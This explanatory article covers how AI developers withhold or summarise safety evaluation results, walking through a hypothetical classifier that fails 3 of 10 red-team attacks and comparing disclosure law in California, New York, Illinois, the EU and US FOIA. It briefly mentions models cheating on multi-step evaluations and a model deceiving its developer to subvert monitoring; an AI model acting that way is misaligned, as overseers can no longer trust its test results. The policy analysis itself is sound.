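# Selective disclosure of AI safety evaluation results and trust in oversight

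## Safety evaluations and how their results come to be withheld

Selective disclosure of AI safety evaluation results means releasing some results and withholding others, or releasing results only to some audiences. A safety evaluation tests an AI model, or the safeguards around it, to assess whether the model could cause serious harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The companies that develop the most capable models run many of these tests themselves and let some outside organisations test their models. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also run tests.

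"Selective disclosure" can mean either a good practice or a fault. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators withhold details that could enable misuse or ruin the test. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) treats selective disclosure as a bias caused by developers' incentive to show their systems in a favourable light. Both kinds occur, and an outsider often cannot tell them apart. People who cannot see a result have to rely on someone who can, and most of the dispute is about who that should be and whether they deserve to be trusted.

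### What an evaluation produces

The score is the most widely shared part of an evaluation, but it means little by itself. In an example from ISED, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of scores to expect from repeating the test with similar questions, runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87% may be no better. NIST, the US standards institute, warns in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* that common ways of analysing such results may rest on implicit assumptions or misstate the uncertainty.

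An evaluation's transcripts are the full record of what the testers typed and what the model answered or did. Readers can use them to check that the score measures what it should. Models sometimes cheat on tests of long, multi-step tasks, and a model that cheats can get the same score as one that passes honestly. NIST's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes using transcript analysis to detect this cheating.

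Someone then has to interpret the scores and transcripts and write a judgement. Developers usually publish theirs in a system card, a document released with a new model that reports its evaluations and safeguards. For example, Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that the model shows no new concerning alignment properties (alignment is the fit between a model's behaviour and its makers' intentions).

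Model reports frequently omit basic details of method, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025). The paper provides a checklist of what readers need when a developer reports tests for chemical and biological dangers. It covers the number of test items, the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the techniques testers used to draw out the model's abilities, and the number of runs. It also covers how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements over the interpretation.

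Four parties have an interest in evaluation results. The developer holds the most information. A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety claims. A regulator is a public authority with legal powers over the developer. The public includes customers, journalists and academic researchers, but also rival companies and would-be attackers, who can read anything published for the others. ISED uses three tiers and groups governments and independent oversight bodies as "trusted actors". Separating evaluators from regulators is useful because an evaluator may see a great deal without having the power to act on it, and a regulator with that power may see little.

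Access can differ even among a developer's own employees. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's own safety rules, promises unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees and minimally redacted ones to all staff with regular clearance.

### One finding in four documents

In a hypothetical case, a developer uses a classifier, a small model that screens conversations, to stop its main model from helping people grow dangerous pathogens. The developer's red team, the staff whose job is to attack its own systems, tries one technique ten times. In three of the ten trials, the classifier misses the attack and the main model gives a harmful answer.

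The internal report contains the figure, the ten transcripts and the exact wording of the attack. The staff add that they had two days, that they tested a slightly older version than the one due for release, and that they do not think the safeguard adequate on its own, though one of them dissents. With only ten trials, the Wilson formula, a standard way to compute a confidence interval for a proportion, gives a range of about 11% to 60% for the true failure rate. The staff's judgement still holds across that range. If attempts are independent and the safeguard fails 30% of the time, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of getting through at least once. At a failure rate of 11%, the chance is still about two in three.

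Before the report goes to a third-party evaluator, the developer removes the wording of the attack, along with all the transcripts, because each one contains it. The evaluator still learns that the safeguard failed in 3 of 10 trials and that staff thought it inadequate, but cannot repeat the attack on the newer version or check the count. One of the seven trials counted as successes may be a half-answer that a stricter grader would have called harmful. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often work with limited and unverifiable information, and have days rather than weeks. A developer can share more than this. Anthropic's policy promises outside reviewers of its risk reports a copy redacted only where needed to obey legal prohibitions or maintain its legal rights. METR's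 *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages that readers of the public version could not see.

The regulator gets a summary: "Adversarial testing identified a partial weakness in one safeguard, and mitigation is under way." The summary omits the rate, the number of trials, the staff's judgement and the dissent. An official with only this sentence cannot tell whether the weakness warrants a phone call or a delay to the release. The law determines what more a regulator could demand, but voluntary promises can leave a developer broad discretion over what to disclose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one company's undertaking to share information with government about models that reach critical capabilities, which lets the company decide what that information includes.

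In the system card, the finding becomes "Our safeguards performed robustly in most adversarial tests, and external experts reviewed our approach." This omits the weakness, and readers cannot tell whether the safeguards held in seven of 10 trials or 9,990 of 10,000. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that real system cards also frequently mention outside evaluators only in the abstract and give little detail of their methods.

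None of these sentences is false. The wording of the attack, which would help someone grow a pathogen, was removed at the first step, and everything the developer cut afterwards was of much less use to an attacker. A failure rate without a method gives a regulator most of what matters while giving an attacker very little help. Even the bare figure arguably draws attention to a vulnerability, and McCaslin and colleagues do ask developers to consider such "attention hazards".

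### Forms of withholding

A developer can most reliably keep a bad result from everyone by not running the test, or by running a version that the model will pass. McCaslin and colleagues cite developers that report results only for models with safeguards in place, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. Readers of such a report can't tell whether the developer never tested the model without safeguards or tested it and withheld the results. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) studies reviews in which outsiders work with access to a company's internal systems and staff. It warns that developers who decide when to invite reviewers may do so when they expect good results.

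Not reporting means that the developer has a result but does not publish it. Outsiders could catch this if a second party had run the same test, but that is rare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models and found that only one party had reported anything for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. The collection covers AI benchmarks in general, so the figure for safety tests alone could differ, but it is probably not much lower, since the most sensitive tests use private questions.

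The phrase "most adversarial tests" in the invented system card is an example of vague reporting. In the same collection, 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. Some of this vagueness is unintentional. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practice as only beginning to emerge, and McCaslin and colleagues point out that companies write their reports under aggressive commercial schedules.

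A developer can also delay a finding, publishing it only after the decision it bears on. If the developer publishes the 3-in-10 figure six months after release, users will have relied on the safeguard for six months without knowing the figure. Any reporting schedule causes some delay, and disputes over wording add more. Anthropic's policy, for example, sets three to six months between risk reports, with quicker updates for certain new models.

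Redaction is the removal of passages from a document that the holder otherwise releases. It is the most honest of these forms when the holder marks each cut, because readers then know that something is missing and roughly where. Anthropic's policy commits the company to disclose the existence of every redaction in the public version of a risk report, and to aim to justify each one briefly. An unmarked cut leaves readers no better off than non-reporting. Some evaluators therefore add a redaction statement, a public note on whether the removed material mattered to their report's conclusions.

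Sealing keeps a recorded finding from an audience by contract, law, classification or court order. Unlike someone who has simply decided not to report a finding, the holder of a sealed finding may no longer be free to change its mind. An evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement may think the public should know about the 3 failures in 10 but be unable to say so. Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of an evaluator's findings, but not of the review's purpose and dates. A silent exit would hide even the fact that the developer took part.

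### Grounds for withholding

Three reasons for withholding evaluation details concern the harm that publishing them could do. The first is misuse. Jailbreak tests try to get a model to ignore its safeguards, and ISED compares publishing them in full to handing the public a step-by-step playbook. The second is the loss of trade secrets, since a detailed account of a test can reveal how a company trains its models. The third, which is specific to testing, is that published questions can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well because they were trained on the questions. ISED therefore proposes that evaluators keep part of every test set private.

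Procedural grounds rest on handling rules, and apply whatever the content could do:

- A contract forbids one party to share what it learned from the other.
- An inquiry is pending, and the body that runs it will not release evidence before it has finished.
- Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a client and its lawyers.
- A government has classified the information, so that only people with clearance may read it.
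- The body that receives a request lacks jurisdiction, meaning that it has no legal authority to obtain the finding or to release it.

Holders of results often list both kinds of reasons for withholding them together. Anthropic's policy gives a non-exhaustive list of reasons to redact: trade secrets, public safety, personal privacy, export controls, national security restrictions and contracts with third parties. California's frontier AI law also mixes the two kinds, according to a summary by the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025).

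A single passage can be withheld on both grounds. Suppose that an outside contractor, working under a confidentiality agreement, devised the attack in the invented finding. The wording is then both dangerous and contractually secret. Repairing the classifier would reduce the danger but leave the contract in force, and the contract could also lapse while the wording was still dangerous. Anyone who wants the passage released therefore has to address each ground separately. The misuse argument barely applies to the figure of 3 in 10, but the confidentiality agreement may cover that figure as fully as it covers the attack. A procedural ground can thus keep harmless material secret, and nobody has to examine the material to invoke it.

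Charnock and colleagues endorse narrow redaction rights that would let a developer remove sensitive material but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) expects that developers may hesitate to disclose stress tests that point to inadequate safeguards. These results are also the most likely to contain a working attack, so a developer that wants to hide an embarrassing result will often have a legitimate security reason to withhold it.

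### Trust in the developer, trust in the overseer

A member of the public who reads only the system card has to trust the developer, its overseer or both. Trusting the developer means expecting the company to test competently and report honestly. Trusting the overseer, whether a regulator or an outside evaluator, means expecting it to obtain the full finding, understand it and act on it. A person can trust one without trusting the other. Someone may assume that companies slant their results but feel safe because an official has the real figure, or may admire the company's engineers but doubt that any official has read the report.

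How much people trust is also separate from whether they should. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues for more trust in the trustworthy and none in the untrustworthy, rather than the popular aim of more trust in general. Her example is the investors who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff too much and gave him their savings. *How to trust intelligently* (O'Neill, 2013) says that trust is well placed when it concerns matters in which the other party is reliable, competent and honest. Trust therefore has to be judged matter by matter, because a developer may be excellent at finding weaknesses but poor at admitting them.

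Warranted trust is trust that matches how reliable the trusted body is. Readers of the invented system card may have high but unwarranted trust in the safeguard. Publishing the 3-in-10 figure would probably lower their trust and bring it closer to what is warranted. Conversely, people may be more suspicious of a habitually secretive developer than its work deserves, even though its safeguard is sound. A survey that records only how much people trust a company cannot show whether that level of trust is warranted.

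The same test applies to overseers. The Gresham College lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* argues that audit is properly linked to trust only where it reveals whether someone is trustworthy, and so gives people reasons to grant or refuse trust. An auditor whose findings outsiders cannot see has difficulty supplying those reasons, so the public must judge it by other evidence, such as its independence or its record in cases that became public. These checks could continue indefinitely, since each overseer could have its own overseer. According to a lecture published by the University of Cambridge, all guarantees are incomplete, and at some point people have to trust without one.

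## What regulators and the public are entitled to see

A test result that a developer withholds can still reach the public if an official obtains it and releases it. Freedom-of-information laws help only with the release, because they cover records that a government body holds. The public cannot use them to get a finding that exists only in the developer's files, so what people can request depends on what officials can demand from developers.

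California, New York and Illinois each have a law on the most capable AI models, and the three laws share much of their wording. All three require developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. None, in its current form, gives officials an express right to see the unredacted versions of what developers publish. The European Union gives its officials far stronger powers than the American states do, but it gives the public little more. US federal law matters mainly for results that developers hand over voluntarily.

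### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers "frontier models", which are trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It addresses catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must have contributed by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

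A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces these risks. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report, which can be a system card. The report must include summaries of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results of those assessments, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law does not define "summary" and requires none of the details on the checklist by McCaslin and colleagues, such as the number of trials or the version of the model tested.

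Developers may redact what they publish when necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. They must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for it allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

These duties apply to redactions, but a summary can leave out a great deal without redacting anything. In the invented case, a safeguard failed in 3 of 10 trials, and the developer reported in the system card that the safeguard "performed robustly in most adversarial tests". On a natural reading of the text, the developer has nothing to describe or justify because it blacked out no passage, and the five-year rule does not require it to keep the ten transcripts.

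The main check on such a sentence is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general could argue that "robustly" is misleading when the failure rate is 30%. The developer could answer that the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, which the law accepts as a defence. Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the revenue threshold.

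State officials receive two kinds of document that the public does not. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. The developer must also report any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

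A safety evaluation will rarely produce such an incident. Three of the four kinds require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, but excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. The 3-in-10 finding would not qualify, so the Office would receive only a summary of it, and only if it was relevant to internal use.

SB 53 gives neither the Office nor the attorney general the power to demand an unredacted copy. The law leaves existing legal remedies intact, however, so the attorney general, who has general powers to subpoena business records in an investigation, might still obtain one. But an official who has read only the summary may have no reason to open an investigation.

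An employee could supply the reason. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing staff who work on critical safety risks for taking information to the attorney general or a federal authority, and from using contracts to stop them. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The red-team member who dissented in the invented case could probably use this route to hand over the transcripts. The section does not cover an outside evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement, who is not an employee, and it does not protect disclosures to a newspaper.

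The state's Public Records Act does not oblige officials to release the incident reports, internal-use reports and employee disclosures they receive. The California Legislature exempted these as whole categories, so officials need not consider whether releasing a particular page would do any harm. The Office must also restrict internal-use reports to staff with a specific need to know. From 2027 it will send the legislature and the governor an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. The legislature wrote in the law's preamble that public trust would "significantly benefit" from more access to information about frontier AI. In the last section, it justified the exemptions by saying that the reports may contain information that could threaten public safety.

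SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer. A confidentiality clause in a federal testing agreement might therefore override a duty to publish, though presumably only if the developer could not comply with both.

In September 2026 California added two laws on AI auditors. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 establishes how third-party verification organisations can assess AI models for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* reports that SB 813 directs the state's Government Operations Agency to write the requirements for selecting and regulating these organisations. Such rules determine who may act as an assessor, but not what a developer must show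 one.

### New York

As the legislature first passed it, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, let officials see more than California's law does. It required a large developer to write a "safety and security protocol" before deploying a frontier model. The developer had to publish a copy, redacted for reasons such as trade secrets, public safety and privacy, and send the same copy to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. If those officials asked, it then had to give them access to the protocol "with redactions only to the extent required by federal law", so it could not withhold a passage from them merely because it contained a trade secret.

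This right covered only the protocol, a plan that had to describe the developer's testing procedure in detail but did not record the results. A separate clause required developers to record the specific tests they used and the results, in enough detail for a third party to replicate the procedure, and to keep that record until five years after the model's deployment ended. No clause entitled officials to see the record on request. In the invented case, the attorney general could have read how the developer planned to attack its own classifier, but would have needed a subpoena or the company's cooperation to learn that three in ten attacks got through.

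The 2025 text would also have given an investigator who got that far a usable record. It prohibited developers from knowingly making "false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in the required documents. The word "omissions" fits the invented system card better than anything in SB 53. Penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law. The compromise kept some of New York's provisions and took much of its wording from California. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports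 that she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) removes the officials' right to the less redacted protocol. It repeals the 2025 article and replaces it with one that repeats California's redaction clause, including the duties to justify redactions and retain the unredacted information for five years, but has no provision for officials to see the redacted material. The new article also drops the word "omissions" and the duty to keep replicable test records. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* lists only the original print of the bill before its signing as chapter 96, so late changes to the wording are unlikely.

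A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law. The statute requires developers to send the office summaries of internal-use assessments and to report critical safety incidents to it within 72 hours. Developers must also publish their frameworks, but they do not have to send the office a fuller version. These requirements are narrower than MultiState's description of the office as receiving developers' safety and security reports in place of the attorney general.

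That could change without new legislation. The New York State Senate gave the office power to consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. Its open-ended list of examples includes sending frameworks to the office, so the office could try to require unredacted frameworks, or even test results. A developer might object that the legislature had just removed a similar right and was unlikely to have meant the office to restore it by rule. New York's office also has slightly more control than California's over the timing of internal-use summaries, because any schedule other than every three months needs its agreement.

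New York blocks public records requests for this material in much the same way as California does. Incident reports are exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law, and any report that the office passes to another government body stays exempt there. The exemption for internal-use assessments refers to assessments made under section 1421, but the duty to submit them is in section 1422. A requester might try to exploit the mismatch, but a court could well treat it as a drafting error, and the state's general exemption for trade secrets would still cover some of the content.

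The 2025 text had no special exemption. The ordinary records law would have applied to any protocol the attorney general held. That law's exemptions for trade secrets and for information that could endanger life or safety depend on what a passage contains. The amendment reduced what officials could see and allowed them to refuse requests for the papers they do receive without examining the contents.

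### Illinois

The original RAISE proposal would also have required outside audits, but New York's lawmakers dropped the requirement before the bill passed. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315, follows California on frameworks, transparency reports and redactions. From 1 January 2028, it also requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance.

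The auditor may see more than anyone else outside the company. The developer must grant it access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything published under the act. The developer may impose security measures, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises, forbidding note-taking and copying, and requiring confidentiality. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result, but the developer still chooses the auditor and pays the fee.

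A compliance auditor has to report whether the developer substantially complied with the act's requirements, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The auditor does not have to run tests or conclude that a model is safe. But the act requires the developer to follow its own framework. If the framework in the invented case ruled out release with a safeguard that staff thought inadequate, the auditor would have good reason to ask for the 3-in-10 report and the transcripts.

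The requirements also include the redaction clause and the ban on misleading statements. On a plain reading, the auditor must therefore consider whether the developer's redactions were necessary and whether its public claims match its records. Neither California nor New York assigns this task to anyone. In Illinois, an auditor entitled to see the failure rate would at least consider the phrase "performed robustly".

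The auditor's report then goes to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a high-level summary of the findings and a copy of the report "with appropriate redactions", and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Both authorities can also request access to the report, but again "with redactions", on the grounds that the act allows for published documents. Illinois officials who make a request may therefore get little or nothing that they did not already have. New York's 2025 text also gave officials the public version first, but a request would then have removed most of the redactions.

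The auditor can therefore read a passage that the attorney general, who enforces the act, has no stated right to read. The Illinois General Assembly evidently expected the state to receive fuller copies sometimes, because it exempted from the Freedom of Information Act "any unredacted version" of an audit report in official hands, as well as the auditor's working papers. It did not say how the state would get these copies, but a developer might offer one, or the attorney general might obtain one in an investigation. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterwards, so it should still exist if someone seeks it during that time.

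The developer redacts the audit report after the auditor has finished, so that year's auditor has no duty to check the redactions. The next year's auditor could examine them when assessing compliance. The act also does not require a redaction statement, though an auditor could volunteer one if the developer's confidentiality terms allowed it.

Staff have somewhat wider protection than in California because they may also report their concerns to the emergency management agency. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one.

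### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes their evaluation results and to provide it to the authorities on request (Article 53 and an annex). For models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, the documentation must also describe evaluation methods in detail and, where applicable, adversarial testing.

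Article 91 gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, power to request this documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. A developer cannot send a redacted copy to protect trade secrets. A company that refuses, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission asked the invented developer for the results of its tests on the classifier, a summary mentioning only "a partial weakness in one safeguard" would be incomplete and would expose the company to a fine. No American state official can use the AI statutes to request those results and have a developer fined for an incomplete answer.

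The Commission can also check the answers it receives. Under Article 92, its AI Office may evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the information it has gathered is insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It may request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. An official who suspected that ten trials were too few could in principle commission a hundred more. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models, including the power to impose fines, date from 2 August 2026. Article 91 does not oblige the Commission to announce a request for information, so it can make one without the public learning of it.

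Routine access comes through the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drew up and the Commission published in July 2025. The code gives developers a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to give the AI Office a Model Report by the time they put a new model on the market, though the code allows limited delays. The report sets out how the company identified and analysed systemic risks, what its evaluations found, what safeguards it applied and why it decided to proceed. It includes random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can judge whether a grader was too lenient. Signatories send the report unredacted unless national security laws that bind them require redactions. This exception could matter to American companies whose government has classified a result.

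The public version is much less detailed. Signatories publish a summarised version of the Model Report only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, but the summary must still include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment's results and of the safeguards in place. The invented system card nearly meets that requirement already. A signatory could therefore send the AI Office the 3-in-10 figure, publish the vague sentence, and still keep its commitment to send a full report.

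Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. The article protects trade secrets and source code, as well as the effectiveness of inspections and audits, public and national security, and the integrity of legal proceedings. It also allows authorities to request only data that are strictly necessary.

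A member of the public can still request the documents under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's general law on access to its institutions' records. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in it. It must also consider releasing the parts of a document that no exception covers. In principle this is more generous than the blanket exemptions in the American states, because the Commission has to weigh the public interest in the particular document. But an applicant would probably struggle to make the case for releasing a Model Report full of commercially sensitive detail, and would have to do so without having read it.

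### Results that developers give to the US government

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from federal agencies, but it has nine exemptions that allow agencies to withhold them. The fourth covers trade secrets and "commercial or financial information obtained from a person and privileged or confidential". Evaluation results can easily count as commercial information, since a developer's business depends on how its models perform. Most of the dispute has been over the word "confidential".

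For many years, an agency that wanted to withhold a document as confidential had to show that releasing it was likely to cause harm. In *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974), the federal appeals court in Washington held that information was confidential if its release would probably make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future, or would substantially harm the supplier's competitive position.

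The same court narrowed that test in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992). A campaign group had asked for safety reports that the nuclear industry's own institute gave the regulator voluntarily, as part of its confidential reviews of plants. The full court kept the harm test for information that the government compels people to provide. It held that Exemption 4 covers voluntarily provided information if the supplier would not customarily release that kind of information to the public. The majority reasoned that a regulator who could not keep such reports private might stop receiving them. The dissenting judges objected that the new rule gave suppliers too much control over what the public could read, because it depended on their own habits of secrecy.

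*Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) arose after a South Dakota newspaper asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received from the federal food stamp programme. The Supreme Court rejected the requirement of substantial competitive harm. It held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is essential. Justice Breyer, joined by two colleagues, would have required the release to cause some genuine harm to the owner's economic or business interests.

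Unpublished results that an AI developer gives a federal tester under a promise of confidentiality closely fit the description in *Argus Leader*. The 3-in-10 figure would qualify as readily as the wording of the attack, so the exemption now depends largely on procedure. A mandatory federal reporting scheme could give the public little more access than a voluntary one. Under the earlier cases, the harm test would have applied to results that developers were forced to submit, but since *Argus Leader* the main questions are the same whether submission is mandatory or voluntary.

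A developer that regularly reports failure rates in its system cards will have trouble showing that it customarily keeps such figures private, while one that never publishes them has an easier case. FOIA thus gives a mild advantage to the less open company, as the dissenters in *Critical Mass* feared.

Requesters have some arguments left:

- Since 2016, FOIA has allowed an agency to withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits release. In *Seife v. Food and Drug Administration* (2022), a federal appeals court in New York held that for Exemption 4 this means harm to the supplier's commercial or financial interests. Some of the harm test thus returned, though a developer can often argue that a damaging result would help its competitors.
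- An agency must release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts.
- The exemption covers information "obtained from a person", and the government does not obtain from a company what its own staff produce. If federal testers attack a model themselves and find that its safeguard fails, the finding is partly theirs. They could still withhold passages that reveal what the developer told them, and might use other exemptions, such as those for classified information and internal deliberations.
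- An agency can decline to promise secrecy. Guidance that the Justice Department issued after *Argus Leader* treats a clear notice that the government will publish the information as a reason against calling it confidential. A federal tester could therefore announce in advance that it will publish failure rates but not attack methods. The developer could then refuse to take part in a voluntary scheme.

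Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act permits agencies to withhold confidential business information, but officials often have to withhold it because the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute, forbids federal employees to disclose much of the same material without legal authority. Agencies must also generally notify a company before releasing information it has marked as confidential, and the company can sue to prevent the release.

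### Who sees what

The table sets out express rights under each regime. General powers of investigation, such as an attorney general's subpoena, come on top of them.

| Regime | What the public sees | What authorities receive | Who may see the unredacted version | What records law does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (since 2026) | Framework; summaries of risk assessments and results | Summaries on internal use; incident reports | No outsider has an express right | Exempts these reports as categories |
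| New York, 2025 text (replaced before taking effect) | Redacted safety protocol | Redacted protocol; incident reports | Attorney general and homeland security division, on request, for the protocol only and subject to federal law | No special exemption; general exemptions apply |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended (from 2027) | Framework; summaries of risk assessments and results | Summaries on internal use; incident reports | No outsider has an express right, though the new office may add reporting duties by rule | Exempts these reports as categories |
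| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from 2028) | As in California, plus an audit summary and the redacted audit report | Redacted audit report; summaries on internal use; incident reports | The auditor | Exempts internal-use and incident reports, unredacted audit reports and working papers |
| European Union, AI Act and Code of Practice | Summarised Model Report, where necessary to address systemic risk | Model Report from signatories; serious incident reports | The Commission, which can also demand documentation and test the model | Commercial and investigative exceptions, weighed against the public interest |
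| United States, federal (voluntary submissions) | Whatever the developer or agency publishes | Whatever the developer agrees to provide | The agency, if the developer agrees | Exemption 4 covers most results that the developer keeps private and submits under a promise of privacy |

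## The case for publishing evaluation results

In California, New York and Illinois, the public sees only summaries that developers write about themselves. People who want developers to publish the results argue first that the public bears the risk. If someone in the invented case gets past the classifier and grows a pathogen, most of the people who fall ill will be neither customers nor shareholders of the developer. They never agreed to the risk, and a company that profits from it can't fairly ask them to trust its word on how likely the harm is.

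The second argument is that outsiders catch mistakes. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) examines a cybersecurity study that Meta published on its own models. Meta described some of its tests as run "without guardrails", but the models kept refusing requests, which suggests that some safeguards were still on. The study may therefore understate what the models could do for an attacker who had removed the safeguards. A one-line conclusion would not have revealed the refusals. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives a similar example. xAI put specific capability thresholds in a draft of its safety rules but dropped them from the final version of August 2025. Its model Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. Outsiders could make that comparison only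 because the draft and the scores were both public.

Outsiders can also test a model themselves once it is on sale. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* describes how Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, tested a DeepSeek model through its public interface, with no funding or special access from the company, and published both improvements and remaining faults. But such testing usually starts after release and covers only the version customers get, so it can't replace the developer's results from testing a model without its safeguards.

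Publication may also change how developers behave. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* argues that rivals find it harder to call a practice impractical once one company has adopted it, and that companies often respond to public ratings when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Investors and firms that build products on a model can use the same information to judge the risks they are taking on.

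The last argument is that a developer free to choose which results it reports will report the ones that make it look good. Economists were studying this problem long before AI, and some concluded that selective reporting doesn't benefit whoever does it.

### How silence can give a result away

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both from 1981, consider a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it. The seller can stay silent but cannot lie. Buyers know that the seller knows the product's quality, so they ask why a seller with good news would withhold it.

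Suppose a safety test scores each model from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with all five scores equally likely. Each developer wants readers to rate its model as highly as possible, and can either publish its score or say nothing. Readers at first assume that an unpublished score is average, a 3, so developers with a 4 or a 5 gain by publishing. The scores still unpublished are then 1, 2 and 3, so readers lower their estimate to 2, and developers with a 3 gain by publishing too.

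| How readers rate silence | Who now gains by publishing | Results still unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Developers with a 4 or 5 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | Developers with a 3 | 1, 2 |
| 1.5 | Developers with a 2 | 1 |
| 1 | Nobody | 1 |

Developers publish every result better than the worst, so readers can infer the worst from silence. Economists call this unravelling. It can happen immediately because a careful reader can work through the reasoning before anyone publishes.

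Vague statements should help a developer no more than silence does. In Milgrom's model, buyers assume the worst that a seller's statement allows. In the invented system card, the developer claimed that the safeguards "performed robustly in most adversarial tests". Readers who know that there were ten trials should assume four failures, because "most" could mean as few as six successes. There were only three failures, so the developer would do better to publish the figure. Readers who do not know the number of trials must allow for a failure rate of nearly half.

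If unravelling worked this well, the public would need little more than an enforced ban on lying, and California's ban on materially misleading statements would meet most of that need. The case for *requiring* publication therefore depends on why unravelling fails.

### Why silence often hides a result

Readers may not know whether there is a result to publish, a possibility Ronald Dye analysed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose that 50 of 100 developers have no result because they never ran the test. The other 50 are split evenly, with ten at each result from 1 to 5. The untested models are as good on average as the tested ones, so their expected result is 3.

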